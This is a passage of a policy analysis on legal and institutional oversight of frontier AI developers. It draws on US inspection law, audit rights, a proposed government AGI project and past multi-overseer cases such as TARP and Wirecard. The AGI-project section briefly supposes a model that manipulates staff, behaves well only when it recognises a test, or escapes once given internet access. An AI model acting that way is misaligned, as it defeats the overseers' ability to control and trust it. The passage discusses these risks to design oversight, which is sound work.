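Federal officials currently examine private models mostly when developers agree to it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before a wider release. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rules out using it to impose licensing. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has withheld a qualifying model from officials.

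The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches by government officials. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. They could get one without suspecting a crime if they showed a judge that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. For AI, such a plan might be a yearly inspection of every large developer.

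In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. It held that a hotel must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before the city punishes it for refusing. The city could still issue an administrative subpoena without evidence of a violation. These requirements would delay an AI inspector but would rarely block one permanently.

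As an exception, officials may inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. The Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads *Patel* as narrowing the exception, but the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such searches, complains in *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* that lower courts have ignored the limit. In a Kansas case about inspections of animal businesses, summarised by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, an appeals court considered an industry's history of warrantless inspections, how heavily the law regulated it, whether other places had similar rules, and the threat it posed.

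A frontier developer might qualify on the last of these, but not yet on the others. A federal licensing law would help the government's case if it set clear limits on inspectors. A court blocked New York's inspections of cannabis businesses because the rules left officers too much discretion, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be easier to defend in court if the law specified what they could examine and let the company challenge unusual demands.

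Inspectors also cannot use a routine inspection to avoid the stricter rules for criminal searches. In May 2025, a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. An AI evaluator who started looking for an employee suspected of stealing model weights would probably have to hand the search to the police.

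These limits may also apply to private verifiers. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required or strongly encouraged the tests. A developer could argue that similar reasoning applies to an IVO that enters the developer's offices under a federal mandate.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

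Developers may argue that an overseer who publishes a trade secret has taken their property. The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that a pesticide maker had given the government. If officials had promised to keep the data confidential, the government could owe compensation for publishing it. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law made clear that officials might disclose it.

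An AI law should therefore tell developers in advance what officials may publish. Even then, a state might lose in court if it demanded too much. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public. Letting a regulator see secrets is easier to defend, especially since federal employees can face prosecution for disclosing them without permission.

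Laws that require companies to publish safety information also raise a free-speech objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought those parts forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the blocked parts.

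The usual reply is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they were not too burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising. The rule would be easier to apply to the date of an incident or the result of a test than to a developer's opinion about whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

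Keeping the report confidential may not solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court objected to a California law that made companies assess how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments private. AI laws would be safer from legal challenge if they required records and test results and left the judgement about risk to an overseer.

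More recent cases have not settled the matter. In November 2025, the appeals court suspended a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks while it considered an appeal. The next month, the developer xAI sued California over a law that requires a public summary of training data, arguing that the law took trade secrets and compelled speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.

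### Giving public power to private verifiers

Opponents of licensed verifiers can also argue that Congress may not hand government power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them.

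The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to help calculate the charges that pay for telephone and internet subsidies. The Court allowed this because the company only advises the commission, which makes the final decisions. It then told lower courts to reconsider several cases about a private horse-racing regulator that can investigate and punish people in the sport.

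The July FRONTIER Act should survive this objection. An IVO could assess a model and recommend changes, but only the commerce secretary could suspend it. The objection would be much stronger if an IVO's refusal automatically kept a model off the market. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court temporarily barred a private regulator of stockbrokers from expelling a firm before a federal agency could review the decision. Congress could give developers a similar right of review, but it would have to decide whether the model could run during the review.

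### What a contract adds

A government customer can require access as a term of the contract, without waiting for a new law. Bullock and colleagues thought in 2024 that the government was reasonably likely to use conditions on federal contracts to oversee frontier AI. Many contracts already let GAO examine records directly related to the work, usually for three years after final payment.

Those records may not include the ones a safety auditor most wants. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court let GAO see what a drug company had spent on manufacturing products for the government, but not its spending on research, marketing or administration. The contracts were for standard products at fixed prices. A developer that sold the Defense Department an existing model could similarly argue that GAO had no right to see the records of how it trained and tested the model.

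An inspector general may be able to obtain company records that contract auditors cannot. In 1986, an appeals court enforced a subpoena from the Defense Department's inspector general for internal audit reports at Westinghouse, a defence contractor. Two years later, another appeals court refused to let the department's contract auditors subpoena similar reports from Newport News Shipbuilding, because their power covered only records that supported what the company charged the government, and the internal audits were not such records.

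Audit access also depends on the type of agreement. The Defense Department often pays for prototypes through agreements that fall outside its normal purchasing rules. Those worth more than $5 million must generally give GAO access to records, but companies with no other recent agreement that allows a government audit are exempt, and officials can waive the requirement. A contract for a dangerous model should therefore list the safety records that auditors may see, including test results and monitoring logs. It should also bind subcontractors, since a cloud company may hold the logs.

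If the network-attacking model began behaving dangerously, a standard clause would let the contracting officer halt the work for up to 90 days. The order would cover only work under the contract, so the company could keep using another copy of the model to write its own software unless the contract prohibited that.

The threat of losing a contract also puts little pressure on a rich company. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a developer that brings in $10 billion a year, $200 million would be 2 percent of annual revenue. To apply more pressure, a government would have to threaten the company's other business.

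The customer may also want fewer safeguards than the developer does, and would then be a poor choice as the only overseer of the work it pays for. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over limits on using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's lawsuit over the label was still unresolved in June.

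A government contract can also reduce what the public learns. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. It normally can't classify a private developer's test results, but it may be able to if the same tests are done under a defence contract. An IVO might have published a summary of how often the model broke into a network, but a government auditor might have to keep that figure secret.

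### When the government builds the system

An inspector general can examine a government project without a warrant or contract clause. GAO also has a legal right to most federal records. Officials can still block this access by classifying information or claiming executive privilege, and they have more reason to do so when the project is their own.

In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in the war effort began asking about a huge site in Washington state that was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Truman that it was part of an important secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Congress now has better arrangements for overseeing secret programmes, but the defense secretary can still limit the details of the most sensitive ones to the senior members of a few committees. Those members may have no technical staff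 cleared to help them.

Secrecy can also hide carelessness. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, killing nine people, three widows sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it on national-security grounds without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment on board but described poor maintenance.

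Executive privilege protects some communications between presidents and their advisers. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised the privilege but ordered the president to hand over recordings for a criminal trial. Officials also claim a weaker protection for drafts and internal debate, arguing that people give franker advice in private. In an AI project, this weaker protection could cover a memo warning against a training run, which a safety overseer would need to read.

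The government would also be judging its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided the jobs between two agencies in 1974. House Democrats wrote in a 2025 letter that one purpose of the split was to increase public confidence in nuclear safety (American Nuclear Society, *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE*, 2025). But the split left the government's own nuclear weapons plants largely supervised by their operator. A secret AI project could easily end up with the same arrangement.

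### A design for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to prevent this in a 2025 design for a project that would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under direct US government control. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The paper takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

The top body is a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give it authority to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a new model inside the project. Its members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors working on site. They would judge only technical safety, and leave strategy towards other countries to the rest of the government.

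A model would have to pass four kinds of checkpoint: before its main training, after that training, before staff use it internally, and before it receives new permissions such as internet access. At each, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The board could approve only by a supermajority, and the project would have to wait if the safety case was not convincing.

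Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking a designated colleague. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it could manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the stop within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. This arrangement allows a faster response to danger, at some risk of sabotage by staff.

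A separate internal audit team, possibly led by a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Department's inspector general and GAO could provide useful basic scrutiny but would probably lack the expertise. The audit team would look for hidden failures, such as a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test. It could also hear formal disagreements from staff, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to remain anonymous.

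A third group, the risk-monitoring team, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and forecast the risk several steps ahead. It would not choose the safeguards or decide whether to proceed. In 1983, the National Research Council recommended clearly distinguishing between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but warned that completely separating the staff could harm communication. Hastings-Woodhouse favours separate staff anyway, with frequent meetings, because people racing to build AGI may be tempted to understate the danger.

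Suppose the technical team wants to give the network-attacking model access to the internet. The risk team estimates a 3 percent chance that the model will escape, and the auditors report that staff never tested one of the safeguards. The board then decides whether the safety case is good enough. Each group does a different job, so if one makes a mistake, the others have a reasonable chance of catching it before the board votes.

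However, the 3 percent estimate might be badly wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to forecast AI catastrophes, and that complete safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Following the design strictly would therefore probably delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delay, but a president who feared losing a race with China might not.

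### The test of the nuclear safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The Safety Board oversees safety at about 100 facilities, mostly connected with nuclear weapons, at ten Department of Energy sites. The president appoints up to five experts to it, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

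The U.S. Code gives the nuclear board strong powers to get information. The board can issue subpoenas, station inspectors at plants and set reporting requirements that bind the energy secretary. The secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, and may deny information only to people who lack clearance or do not need it for their duties. Private companies run many of the plants, and their duty to cooperate is limited to what their contracts require or they agree to.

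| | Proposed AGI board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Can demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Can require an answer to its advice | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop work | Yes | No |
| Effect of having too few members | Work should stop at the next checkpoint | Work continues |

Under the U.S. Code (2023), the nuclear board sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. After the final version appears, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it. If the board repeats a rejected recommendation, the secretary has another 30 days to make a final decision and must publish the reasons, except for classified material. A secretary who accepts at that point has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

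Even without extensions, the process could take about 560 days, long enough for roughly five major AI releases at the recent pace. For an imminent or severe threat, the recommendation goes straight to the president, who may reject it too.

By the board's own account, this system worked tolerably well for most of three decades. As recently as July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the secretary had not denied it any information in the previous six months. But the board had already fallen to two members that January, one short of a quorum, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), which warned that a board with only one member could not make recommendations or hold hearings. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the acting chair's term ended in October 2025, leaving a single member.

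The Department of Energy then began to restrict the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to information. In a memo of 10 March 2026, the department told its field offices not to share draft safety standards or the executive branch's internal deliberations, and to send requests they were unsure about to headquarters. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in April that the law left the board to decide what information it needed. Congress had strengthened the board's access rights in 2019 after the department tried similar restrictions.

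The department's memo correctly says that the board only advises, that its authority does not cover every building at a site, and that the president and secretary have wider duties to protect security. But the law specifically gives the board access to weapons information it needs for its work. It also forbids the board from publishing protected internal deliberations, which implies that the board may read them.

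In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight explicit refusals and many unanswered requests, and described the restrictions on its access as the most serious in its history. Because of them, staff could not finish reviewing the electrical testers at a Texas plant that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* confirmed that month that the board still had only one member. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still could not fully examine the government's Nevada nuclear site.

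The board can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but a lawsuit between the board and the department is unlikely because both belong to the executive branch. The board's main remedy is to tell Congress and the public, which works only if someone in either group is willing to pressure the secretary.

Binding authority would fix part of this problem. A department can ignore an adviser, but a project that needs the AGI board's approval has a reason to answer the board's questions and fill its vacancies. However, the president might fill the seats with loyalists. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals, a president could probably also remove members until enough of the board agreed to let the project proceed.

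Congress could make this harder by forbidding the project to spend money on training or using a model without the board's approval. It could also bind the project's contractors directly instead of relying on their consent, and require the board to send Congress its safety case and each member's vote. A determined president might still appoint a compliant board, but members of Congress would learn about it in time to object.

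### A company partly under government control

The categories become harder to apply when the government takes partial control of a developer. In 2025, the US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and a special share in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions. The Defense Production Act might give the government more control if Congress renewed the relevant powers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use it to make companies accept defence contracts and to redirect so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is disputed how much of this the act allows.

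Suppose that in 2028 the government directs 60 percent of a developer's computing power to a secret defence project and takes a share in the company that lets the president veto releases. The company keeps its own managers and still sells a chatbot. Both the chatbot and the secret project use copies of the same model.

Courts would probably still treat an AI developer as private during a temporary government takeover. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because the government had created it for public aims and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. But in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), an appeals court treated a mortgage company as private even though a federal agency had taken it over, because the takeover was not meant to be permanent. A temporary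 takeover could therefore leave officials making the important decisions in a company that does not have a government agency's duties to the public.

| Overseer | The chatbot | The secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor or IVO | Keeps its access, unless the model becomes classified | Needs clearances and the government's permission |
| California's attorney general | Keeps most powers | Has very little power over federal work |
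| EU AI Office | Keeps its powers if the chatbot is on sale in the EU | Has none over systems used only for military purposes |
| Inspector general and GAO | Have little reach | Can examine officials' decisions and contract records |
| Congressional committee | Keeps its subpoena power | Keeps it, but may have to hold hearings in secret |

If the chatbot then breaks into a hospital's computers, California's attorney general will want the model's logs. The federal government may object that the logs would reveal how the secret version works. The hospital and the public could lose information they would have had if the company were still fully private. The Defense Department's inspector general might see the logs but would have no general authority to decide whether the company had broken California law.

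The FRONTIER Act would also put IVOs in an awkward position, because the Commerce Department would license them to judge a company that the government partly controls. An IVO that criticised the model might worry about losing its licence. The commerce secretary could still suspend the model in an emergency, but might hesitate to stop a project that the president wanted.

A law authorising the takeover could require the company to continue its existing audits and incident reports, and give one inspector general authority over every official who helped control the company. The law should also require the company to keep separate logs for the chatbot and the secret project from the first day, so that investigators could examine an attack by the chatbot without asking for most of the secret material.

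## How overseers with overlapping mandates have shared the work

A company that ran both a public chatbot and a secret defence project would have a hired auditor, a state attorney general, an inspector general and Congress each overseeing a different part of its work. No government has much experience of dividing such oversight for AI. But governments have assigned several overseers to a bank rescue, a pandemic relief law, a group of intelligence agencies and the accounts of listed companies, and each case provides some evidence of how well the division worked.

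### The 2008 bank rescue

In October 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to prevent a collapse of the banking system. The Treasury's first proposal included no oversight and would have stopped any court or agency from reviewing its decisions. Congress instead gave the programme four overseers. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* (Copeland, 2008) compares their original powers.

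| Overseer | Main powers | What the law left out | Reports to Congress | First activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Access to all TARP records and staff; TARP had to fix the faults GAO found or tell Congress why not | Power to bring prosecutions | At least every 60 days | Met Treasury officials on 9 October 2008 |
| Special inspector general | Audits, investigations and subpoenas for documents | Any duty on TARP to act on the audits | Every three months | Took office in December 2008 |
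| Congressional Oversight Panel (five members chosen by party leaders) | Hearings, sworn testimony and information from federal agencies | Subpoenas | Every 30 days | First report on 10 December 2008 |
| Financial Stability Oversight Board (five senior officials) | Review of policy, advice to the Treasury, referral of suspected fraud | Subpoenas, and any right to information | Every three months | First meeting on 7 October 2008 |

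The board was the least independent of the four. One of its members was the Treasury secretary, who was therefore overseeing his own decisions.

The law also required eleven bodies to write 18 types of report for six recipients, none of whom got all of them. Copeland quotes a lawyer who complained that Congress had included everyone's favourite idea, with "no one thinking hard about how all of them fit together". None of the reports had to cover what the banks did with the money, the question many members of Congress cared about most.

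Overlap helped fill that gap. On 2 December 2008, GAO recommended that the Treasury find a way to tell whether banks were using the money as intended. The Treasury doubted that it needed to monitor individual banks. Eight days later the panel asked what the banks had done with the money, and on the same day a Treasury official promised a House committee that the department would track each bank's spending. In early 2009 the special inspector general put the question to about 360 recipients. Nearly all replied, and most said they had used at least some of the money to lend.

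The two new watchdogs started late. The Treasury made its first payments on 28 October 2008. By the time the panel issued its first report and the Senate confirmed Neil Barofsky as special inspector general, six weeks later, the Treasury had committed a large part of the money.

Barofsky's authority was also uncertain, because the law mentioned only programmes set up under two of its sections, and the Treasury was already considering others. In April 2009 Congress amended the law to extend his authority to most of the rescue. The amendment also required the Treasury to fix the faults he found or explain why not, and required him to work with other inspectors general to avoid duplication.

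### What the rescue's overseers achieved

The panel's most useful work was checking whether the Treasury got fair prices. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid about $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. That July it estimated that 11 banks had paid the Treasury only about 66 percent of the fair price to buy back warrants, which are options to buy a company's shares. Later sales brought prices much closer to the panel's estimates. Credit Slips' *COP Farewell* (2011), a blog post by the panel's outside counsel, says that the panel probably saved taxpayers billions of dollars. He is not a neutral judge, but the warrant sales make his claim plausible.

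The panel could also criticise the policy as a whole, which auditors tend to avoid doing. In its final report, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) argued that the rescue had encouraged very large banks to take bigger risks, because they could expect taxpayers to cover the losses.

Without subpoena power, the rescue panel could get records from federal agencies but could not make a bank hand over emails or send a witness. Citigroup's chief executive testified voluntarily in March 2010. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis, did have subpoena power, and used it in June 2010 when Goldman Sachs was slow to produce what the commission wanted. An AI panel with the rescue panel's powers could read CAISI's files but could read a developer's files only if the developer agreed.

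The special inspector general's office had more success against individual wrongdoers. SIGTARP (2024), its last quarterly report, lists more than $11.4 billion recovered and 476 defendants prosecuted by the Justice Department and others. Courts sent 328 of them to prison, including 75 bankers. In one of its last cases, over money meant to demolish derelict buildings in Chicago, the office worked with the FBI, tax investigators and two other inspectors general. Each agency could fairly count the same conviction, so adding up their totals could count the same result more than once, and the $11.4 billion should not be credited to one office alone.

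By March 2011 the Treasury had answered 75 reports from GAO, the special inspector general and the panel, or about one every 12 days, according to testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *TARP Oversight* (2011). It had also adopted more than 120 of their recommendations. The official in charge of TARP told the committee that the oversight had improved the programme. He had reason to praise it, since he was speaking to people who controlled his budget, but the number of recommendations adopted suggests that the overseers were not merely repeating one another.

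It is much harder to say how much money the oversight saved. The expected cost of TARP fell from about $356 billion to $25 billion, and the committee's chairman credited effective oversight. Most of the fall probably came from the Treasury spending far less than Congress had allowed, markets recovering and banks repaying what they owed. Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, thought even the $25 billion figure understated the cost, because it ignored the risk taxpayers had taken. He also complained that the committee had outsourced its own job.

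These overseers had a large advantage that AI overseers may lack, because banks that took public money had to expect questions about it. A frontier developer can build a dangerous model without public money.

### The 2020 pandemic funds

Congress reused much of this design in March 2020, when it passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion relief law. The law assigned oversight work to a special inspector general for pandemic recovery in the Treasury, GAO, and a five-member Congressional Oversight Commission, for which congressional leaders never agreed on a chair. It also set up the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of existing inspectors general.

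Disputes soon arose over what "this Act" meant in the CARES Act, which had two main divisions, each with its own programmes. It was not always clear whether the phrase meant the whole law, one division or a smaller part. In June 2020, PRAC (2020) told Congress that an opinion from Treasury lawyers had affected its efforts to get spending data. In August, in GAO's *Letter Regarding Report of Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery* (2020), its general counsel defended GAO's authority over all the pandemic money against a narrower reading by the special inspector general, Brian Miller. Congress settled the argument about PRAC that December by amending the law.

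The longest dispute was over Miller's own authority. He wanted to examine the Payroll Support Program, which helped airlines pay their staff, and the Coronavirus Relief Fund for state and local governments, but the Treasury's ordinary inspector general was already overseeing both. According to a Justice Department opinion, by January 2021 the Treasury's inspector general wanted a ruling that gave that office exclusive jurisdiction, while Miller offered to share the work through a joint task force.

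On 29 April 2021, Justice Department lawyers ruled against Miller, finding that his authority covered only the programmes in one part of the law, the Coronavirus Economic Stabilization Act (Justice Department, *Authority of the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery to Oversee Programs*, 2021). Miller said the decision would impede oversight of trillions of dollars (Government Executive, *Watchdog Alleges ‘Turf Battles’ Over Pandemic Oversight*, 2021). According to KION, he had to drop some work and hand over other cases, including criminal investigations and leads.

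Miller called the result "permanently reduced oversight", in a report quoted in Accounting Today's *Justice Department strips stimulus watchdog of power*. PRAC's chair, Michael Horowitz, replied that the Treasury's inspector general could go on overseeing both programmes exactly as before. Both may have been right, because the ruling left the programmes with an overseer but removed a second set of investigators. Moving a half-finished criminal case to a new team usually delays it, though nobody has shown that a particular fraud escaped as a result.

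The bank rescue law originally had a similar drafting fault, which Congress fixed in under seven months. Miller also asked Congress to clarify his mandate, but it did not restore the authority he had lost, and his office closed in 2025. New AI laws will probably contain similar mistakes, so it matters whether Congress fixes them. A bill that gives one inspector general authority over "activities under this Act" could start the same argument the first time CAISI tests a model under an older law. Listing the programmes by name would be safer, provided someone could add new ones quickly.

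### The shared data centre

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) was more successful at sharing data than Congress was at dividing mandates. In 2021, it used $40 million from a later relief law to set up the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence. The centre collected data from many agencies and lent its analysts to inspectors general and other investigators, who kept control of their own cases.

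In one of its searches, analysts went through more than 33 million applications for two kinds of pandemic business loan and checked suspicious Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration. They found 69,323 questionable numbers on loans worth $5.4 billion. The lending agency had the applications and the Social Security Administration had the true records, so neither could have found the pattern from its own files.

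Most of the money had already gone out. The lending agency's inspector general later estimated that fraudsters might have obtained over $200 billion from the two schemes. FEDagent's *DOJ Recovers $1.4 Billion Stolen in COVID-19 Fraud, Pleads for More Resources* reports that by 2024 a Justice Department task force had charged more than 3,500 people and recovered over $1.4 billion, less than 1 percent of that estimate. A centre that opened before the first loan might have stopped many of the payments. In 2025 Congress extended PRAC to 2034, evidently because it valued the work.

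AI overseers could also combine records, for example to compare the computing power a developer rented with the training runs it declared. There are only a few frontier developers, so the records would be few enough that a skilled analyst using spreadsheets might do as well as a data centre. Pooling security details is riskier than pooling dates, model names and computing totals.

### Canada's two review bodies

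Canada has two bodies that review its national-security agencies. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), created in 2017, has up to 11 members from the House of Commons and the Senate, all with Top Secret clearance, according to NSICOP. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has appointed experts and professional staff. It also investigates complaints from the public.

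NSIRA can see more than NSICOP. According to its own guidance, NSIRA has a right to any information a department holds except cabinet confidences. The law bars NSICOP from seeing cabinet confidences and some other material, such as the identities of confidential sources, and ministers can refuse it certain operational details.

Each body's founding law requires it to cooperate with the other to avoid unnecessary duplication. A memorandum published by NSIRA sets out how they do this. Their staff must meet at least once a year and also talk when either body starts planning its reviews or changes its plans significantly. They try not to review similar subjects at the same time. Each can give the other classified versions of its past reports, and a named official on each side handles requests.

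But the memorandum has weaknesses. It is not legally binding, either side can leave with 30 days' notice, and the two bodies settle disputes by informal discussion. Before one body passes on information that came from a department, it must consult that department, which can then object to NSICOP seeing it. The agencies under review therefore have some influence over what their reviewers tell each other. An AI law that copied this clause would let a developer argue against its auditor sharing a finding with a regulator.

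In March 2023, after press reports of Chinese interference in Canadian elections, the prime minister asked the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) to look into foreign interference. NSIRA concentrated on how intelligence about China's activities had reached decision-makers, while NSICOP examined the wider threat and the government's response. They published their reports within a week of each other, in May and June 2024.

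They had divided the subject sensibly but still needed many of the same documents from the same agencies, and a public inquiry was asking for them too. NSICOP had reported that some members of Parliament were knowingly helping foreign states. In January 2025 the inquiry's head, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, found the situation less clear-cut than NSICOP had suggested. NSICOP's stronger claim might have stood if the government had treated a third review as needless duplication.

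Sharing can also be built into routine reports. According to NSICOP's *Reporting requirements for 2024*, twelve government organisations must report every year on how they avoid complicity in mistreatment by foreign states, and ministers send copies to both bodies, so neither has to ask the other for them.

There is still little evidence on whether the statutory duty works. NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts nine completed reviews, but that number doesn't measure how much work the duty saved. Parliament was supposed to review NSICOP's law after five years, but that review was still outstanding in 2024. A fair test would be to ask the agencies how often both bodies requested the same files and compare the answer with the years before the memorandum. An AI law could require developers to count such duplicate requests from the start.

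### Wirecard and the fraud between two overseers

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trustee accounts was missing, and it soon filed for insolvency. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how German overseers had missed the fraud.

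Two organizations used to share the work of checking listed companies' accounts in Germany. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined the accounts first, with the company's consent. BaFin, the public financial regulator, stepped in if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, and could also take over if it had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

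This worked quite well for ordinary mistakes. Companies refused to cooperate only 33 times in 1,537 examinations over 15 years. They rejected FREP's findings in 68 other cases, and BaFin's own examination found errors in about 80 percent of those. But a high rate of cooperation offers little protection against fraud, since a company whose managers are lying can cooperate and hand over forged documents.

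| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2015 to December 2016 | FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts and found no error |
| 2016 to 2018 | FREP did not select the next three years' accounts, despite allegations in the press, and BaFin did not ask it to |
| February 2019 | After reports in the *Financial Times*, BaFin asked FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018 |
| October 2019 | The examination widened to Wirecard's business with outside partners, and Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate |
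| April 2020 | KPMG reported that Wirecard had not produced key bank statements |
| May 2020 | FREP sent BaFin its first report on the examination |
| 16 to 18 June 2020 | Wirecard's auditor, EY, told BaFin about forged account balances, and BaFin alerted prosecutors |

BaFin waited about 15 months for a report on the examination it had requested from FREP. It had never before asked FREP for a report in the middle of an examination, partly because the two bodies disagreed about whether the law allowed it. BaFin needed substantial doubts before it could take over the examination, but it could hardly form them without knowing what FREP was doing.

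FREP and BaFin also disagreed about who was responsible for investigating fraud. They discussed it at a meeting in October 2015 but came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. FREP believed that neither body's procedures were meant for investigating suspected crimes. BaFin believed that neither could investigate them fully, but that FREP should still examine accounts that might be fraudulent. FREP later said that BaFin could have taken over, since BaFin knew how little FREP could do. BaFin replied that the law gave it no right to do so.

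FREP could not question Wirecard's business partners, and its budget for special examinations was €400,000 in 2018, while KPMG's investigation reportedly cost €10 million. But ESMA judged that both FREP and BaFin had enough staff for their normal work. Prosecutors had the powers to investigate a fraud, but they relied on BaFin or FREP to alert them, and both bodies thought they needed strong evidence before raising an alert.

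Secrecy laws made this worse. BaFin could not give FREP what it learned from policing the stock market, because FREP was a private body. The authority that oversees auditors could not normally warn either of them that a company's auditor had broken the rules. A memorandum between BaFin and FREP committed them to consult continually but could not override these laws.

ESMA's reviewers were cautious in their claims. They examined only one company, and did so with hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. They thought that better examination might have exposed the fraud sooner, but that even much wider powers would not have guaranteed it. The investors' group BETTER FINANCE (2020) thought the review too gentle on BaFin, which had responded to the *Financial Times*'s reporting by filing a criminal complaint against two of its journalists. Prosecutors later dropped the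 complaint. ESMA did criticise both bodies for neglecting press reports, but its review largely left out BaFin's policing of the market, including a two-month ban on betting against Wirecard's shares.

### What Germany changed

In its recommendations, ESMA assumed that Germany would keep both bodies. Its proposals included better progress reports from FREP, wider powers to question outsiders, and looser secrecy rules. Germany went further with a 2021 law that made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts from January 2022, ending FREP's role. BaFin can now question third parties, search premises with a judge's approval and tell the public that an examination is under way. The law also made it easier for BaFin and the auditors' overseer to share information, and restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, some of whom had traded in Wirecard.

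Giving the work to a single body prevents disputes over who is in charge, but teams within that body can still fail to share information. ESMA found that one BaFin team had received a complaint that raised questions about Wirecard's accounts and never passed it to the accounting team. Merging FREP's work into BaFin does not fix this problem, and it leaves no second examiner of accounts responsible for noticing if BaFin is slow or mistaken.

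Like the German system, the July text of the FRONTIER Act has a private examiner act first and sets a high bar for the government to step in. It avoids Germany's worst mistake, because the government would see each IVO report as soon as the developer did. But an official who became worried between reports would need to see the work in progress, including the tests the IVO had decided not to run.

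### Which rules made a difference

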